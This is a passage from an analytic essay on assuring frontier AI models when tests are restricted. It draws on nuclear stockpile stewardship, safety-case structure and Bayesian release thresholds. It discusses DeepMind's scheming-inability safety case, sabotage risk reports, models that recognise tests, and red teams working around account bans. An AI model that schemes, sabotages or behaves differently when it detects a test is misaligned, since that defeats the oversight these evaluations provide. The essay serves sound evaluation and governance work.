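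Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads for the same government, and they have competed for work. In 2007, teams led by the two laboratories submitted rival designs for the replacement warhead, according to the National Academies. The laboratories have also estimated uncertainty in different ways, so one may notice what the other's method misses. AI companies compete too, but they keep their weights and training records secret from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which was a useful start, but neither got nearly as much access as a weapons laboratory has.

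A frontier AI model meets the condition on access only for its own developer, and it meets the other conditions partly or not at all. Stockpile stewardship is therefore good evidence that other methods can replace testing, but weak evidence that an AI developer could replace it now.

### Reduced confidence as the aim

Opponents of the test ban saw the loss of confidence as its main drawback, but for many supporters, less confidence in new designs was part of the purpose. A government that can't test a new kind of warhead has less reason to build one or rely on it. The treaty's preamble refers to constraining improvements to nuclear weapons and ending the development of advanced new types.

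The ban on explosive testing reduces confidence in new weapons more than in old ones. The National Research Council found that nuclear powers could probably modify weapons within the range of their past tests without new explosions. It thought that even very small secret tests were unlikely to let Russia develop new strategic capabilities outside that range. The ban also favours countries with long test records. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports specialists' warning that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

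The same defense is weaker for restrictions on AI tests, such as one meant to keep anyone from perfecting an AI system for attacking power grids. The nuclear test ban works partly because governments want to know that a warhead works before they depend on it, and because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. A criminal can easily try an AI-written attack and loses little if it fails. A company can also sell a model without knowing how dangerous it is, so restricting tests would hold it back only if it needed the missing evidence to get permission to release the model.

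## Weighing restricted tests together with other evidence

Every year the directors of the American weapons laboratories combine inspections, experiments and simulations into one written judgment about the warheads. An AI developer that can't run every test it wants has a similar job. It may have a few red-team reports, some evidence from the model's design and a list of questions nobody could investigate, and someone has to decide whether this is enough to release the model.

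### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides it into claims, an argument, evidence, and doubts, called defeaters. A developer might claim that its chatbot won't help amateurs write computer viruses. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the chatbot refuses these requests and that its refusals are hard to get around. The developer keeps dividing the claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, for example that the red team wrote only in English. To finish the case, the developer has to refute every doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

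Restrictions often weaken the inference from what testers measured to what the developer wants to claim. If a red team failed for 200 hours, the developer may want to claim that criminals will fail too, but that follows only if the red team was at least as well equipped as the criminals. Bloomfield and Rushby think that red-teaming and other black-box methods give "very low confidence", and they prefer arguments from design where these exist. For example, a civil nuclear reactor doesn't hold enough fissile material to explode like a bomb, which is a better reason not to fear an explosion than a calculation that one is improbable.

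Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how much a claim can depend on the testers. Their hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and argues that its safeguards keep the risk below a set level. A red team tries to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. A mathematical model then estimates how far that extra effort would put novices off. The estimate holds only if:

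- the requests are typical of those novices would make
- the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones customers will face
- the model behaves in the test as it would in use
- the red team is more skilled than the novices, with comparable resources and a good incentive to succeed

A restriction can undermine the last condition. If the company closes their accounts after a few attempts, testers may make less progress than a criminal with a supply of stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues would let the red team keep its accounts and add a time penalty whenever the company would have banned someone. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try. A reader can then see that those estimates are judgments used in place of a forbidden test.

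Real safety cases are less tidy. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company argued that a model would need both a top human's ability to act unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one. Bloomfield later joined a team that spent about four person-months reviewing the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked this level of stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked it in real use.

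They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. That case is enough to put the claim in doubt, although their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

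*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. A safety case that a company writes only to confirm a decision can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic formality. The warning is fair, but AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about how their decisions affect the finished product.

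A long argument is also fragile if every part of it has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that depended on seven parts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be 48%. An argument with several separate routes to the same conclusion could be sturdier.

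### When the evidence is strong enough for release

How strong the evidence must be depends on how much loss a mistake would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the new evidence, that the model is unsafe. Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at most 1/(L × O). When this condition holds, releasing the model has no greater expected loss than holding it back.

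Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay (L = 100) and starts at even odds that the model is unsafe (O = 1). All figures in this example are illustrative. To justify release, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower, which leaves at most about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. Suppose also that the test uses a fixed list of prompts and that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If an unsafe model's harm rate is one in 100, reaching that ratio takes 915 responses, all harmless. If it is one in 10,000, it takes 92,097.

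A good red team can reach the threshold much faster. In each campaign, the discriminating team described earlier has a 90% chance of flagging an unsafe model and a 10% chance of flagging an acceptable one. If two independent campaigns find nothing, the likelihood ratio is (0.1/0.9)², or 0.012, just above the threshold. With three, it falls to 0.0014, well below the threshold.

Now suppose the company allows only black-box access for a few days, and the catch rate falls to 50%. Three clean campaigns give (0.5/0.9)³, or 0.17, which leaves a 15% chance that the model is unsafe. The team would need eight clean campaigns to reach the threshold. That would also burden good developers, because an acceptable model has only a 43% chance of getting through eight campaigns without a false alarm.

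The developer also has evidence from the model's design, such as an analysis of how it filtered the training data. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, the total is 0.05, still five times too high. Releasing the model would carry a 4.9% chance of a mistake as bad as 100 needless delays, for an expected loss of 4.9 delays. The expected loss from waiting is only 0.95 delays. The design evidence would still reduce the testing needed, to six limited campaigns.

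People will disagree about the inputs. If the regulator had started with a 10% suspicion that the model was unsafe, the threshold would be 0.09, and the three limited campaigns plus the design evidence would meet it. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, even the three unrestricted campaigns would fall slightly short. A company may also choose a lower L than the public would, because it bears the losses from a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a wrong release.

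### When every source misses the same fault

Multiplying the ratios assumes an unsafe model that gets past one source of evidence is no more likely than other unsafe models to get past the next. This is usually too optimistic, because red teams read the same papers, try similar attacks and work under the same restrictions.

Suppose one unsafe model in five has a fault that nobody can find with black-box access, perhaps because it appears only after retraining. A campaign flags these models no more often than acceptable ones. It catches 60% of the other unsafe models, so its overall catch rate is still 50%. Eight clean campaigns now give a likelihood ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.009, and more campaigns barely lower it, as with a model that recognises every test. To reach 0.01 with such campaigns alone, the regulator would have to believe that fewer than one unsafe model in 100 has a fault that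 they would all miss.

Evidence about a system's design can make up for the limits of restricted tests if it would reveal a fault that those tests could miss. But if the training data would look just as good for a model with that fault, the design evidence adds little.

| Evidence, none of which finds a fault | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns with full access | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
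| Three with limited access | 0.17 | 15% |
| Eight with limited access | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Three with limited access, plus design evidence | 0.05 | 5% |
| Three with limited access and a hidden fault possible | 0.27 | 21% |
| Eight with limited access and a hidden fault possible | 0.20 | 17% |
| Three with limited access, plus design evidence that misses the same fault | 0.21 | 17% |

Nobody has a good way to measure this overlap in practice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expressed their verdict on the Google DeepMind case in words rather than numbers, partly because its pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. Kaur also leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence.

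The arithmetic is still useful for choosing the next test. Starting from the last row of the table, a fourth black-box campaign would lower the ratio only from 0.21 to 0.20. One campaign with access to the weights would lower the ratio to 0.02 if it caught 90% of all unsafe models.

### What to do about a gap

If the restriction stays, the developer can narrow its claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim with weak support and a weaker claim with better support. A developer might claim that the chance of losses from a cyberattack exceeding a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage, rather than that the model poses no risk of cyberattack. Narrowing the claim is more honest but doesn't make the model safer. If a company tested its model only in English and sells it worldwide, a claim about English gives many of its customers no assurance.

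Restricting the use as well can close that difference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for assuring the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". The developer in the example might supply only a few hospitals, without web access, and add a conventional program that blocks dangerous drug doses. If these measures reduced the harm from a mistake to ten times the harm from a delay, the threshold would rise to 0.1. Evidence giving a value of 0.05 would then be enough, but 0.21 would still be too high.

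A staged release can also supply some of the missing evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses this as "bootstrapping". It suits systems whose mistakes people can notice quickly and undo.

Delay makes sense if it will produce evidence that could change the decision. Three additional limited test campaigns would settle the matter if they were independent, but if they all had the same blind spot, the developer could wait years and learn almost nothing unless the testers got better access. A British developer of image models might reasonably wait a few months for ministers to authorise direct tests, but an indefinite wait is harder to justify.

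The remaining option is to accept the risk openly. British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, whoever is responsible for a risk may decide to go ahead when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Admitting this risk was better than claiming there was none. By contrast, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind listed doubts about its own case without estimating them or explaining why they were acceptable. Even an open decision by a company has the weakness that the people who might be harmed took no part in it.

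Other people can at least dispute an argument that is written down. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Claude model, automating research and development. METR did not think the report's argument adequately supported this conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low. In a post about the review, METR (2026) wrote that it expected changes to the public version of the report.

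### Who has to prove what

Many models will be neither clearly safe enough nor clearly dangerous, and whether they are released will depend on who bears the burden of proof. In the example, a developer that bears the burden has to show that the chance its model is unsafe is no more than about 1%. If a regulator instead had to show that the model was more likely unsafe than not, the model could be released as long as that chance was below 50%. The restricted evidence leaves the chance at 5%, or 17% with a shared blind spot, so the model would be released only if the regulator bore the burden.

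American law uses both approaches. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Most household products go on sale without approval, and the regulator has to show that a product is hazardous before it can force a recall.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on AI developers is that they control most of the evidence. A company that refuses access to objectors can protect its release if they have to prove danger, but it weakens its own case if it has to prove safety. Similar reasoning applies to definitions. Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms count as severe, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replied that until society does, "the onus is on GDM" to state the scale of harm its case covers.

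There are good objections to a strict burden of proof. For some very rare harms, no feasible amount of testing could meet the threshold, so regulators might block every model, including ones that would save lives. Large companies could afford to produce the evidence more easily than small ones. And sometimes developers can't supply the evidence because the law forbids the test.

It therefore seems best to require developers to show that a system is safe where a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, and to require governments to provide lawful tests where their own laws obstruct testing. For a low-risk system such as a recipe assistant, it is more reasonable to ask objectors to show the harm.

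### Reporting the tests that nobody ran

Readers can't allow for a missing test if they don't know about it. Kaur proposes a standard table for each kind of harm, listing the number of independent trials, the number of failures, how often the test catches a model with a known fault, and the strongest claim the result supports. If no feasible test could support the claim, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. In nine public documents from AI developers, however, Kaur found only one measure of harm with exact counts of both failures and trials.

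When a restriction prevents a test, a report should also describe the test, who or what prevented it, which claims depended on it, and what evidence took its place. In the worked example, the developer should write that it gave testers black-box access for a few days, that it refused their request for the weights, and that nobody knows whether retraining would bring back a dangerous ability. Readers would learn much more from this than from a statement that three red teams found nothing.

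Some details need to stay secret. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers say that hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as redacted, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

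Reviewers don't check every report in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report and had not done so. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which the public could get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator got the full one.

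### Whether a refusal of access is evidence

A company that refuses access may be hiding a fault, or it may be protecting trade secrets, guarding against theft or saving its staff's time. The refusal is evidence of danger only if companies with unsafe models refuse more often than companies with safe ones. Suppose that 60% of companies with unsafe models would refuse, compared with 40% of those with safe models. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a regulator who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% should raise that estimate to 60%.

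That is a small change compared with the loss of the tests themselves. In the worked example, limiting access multiplied the likelihood ratio of three clean campaigns by more than 100.

The reason for a refusal also matters. When the law forbids access, or the White House asks a company to withhold a model from foreign testers, the public can infer almost nothing about the model from the refusal. A refusal is more suspicious when the company gave testers access to its previous model and doesn't explain the change. Even then, a company can deliberately hide only what it knows or suspects, so the refusal is little evidence about faults it has never looked for.

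Regulators could make refusals more informative by removing the innocent reasons for them. Suppose testers worked in a supervised room on the company's own computers, and the government paid for the staff time. If 5% of companies with acceptable models still refused, compared with 30% of those with unsafe models, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 6.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. Every seller except the worst therefore has a reason to disclose. AI companies are far from meeting these conditions, because giving testers access is expensive and a developer often doesn't know how its model would do in a test it has never run. Outsiders also need to know that a refusal happened,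 and in the dispute over Apollo's access to OpenAI, it is still unclear whether one did.
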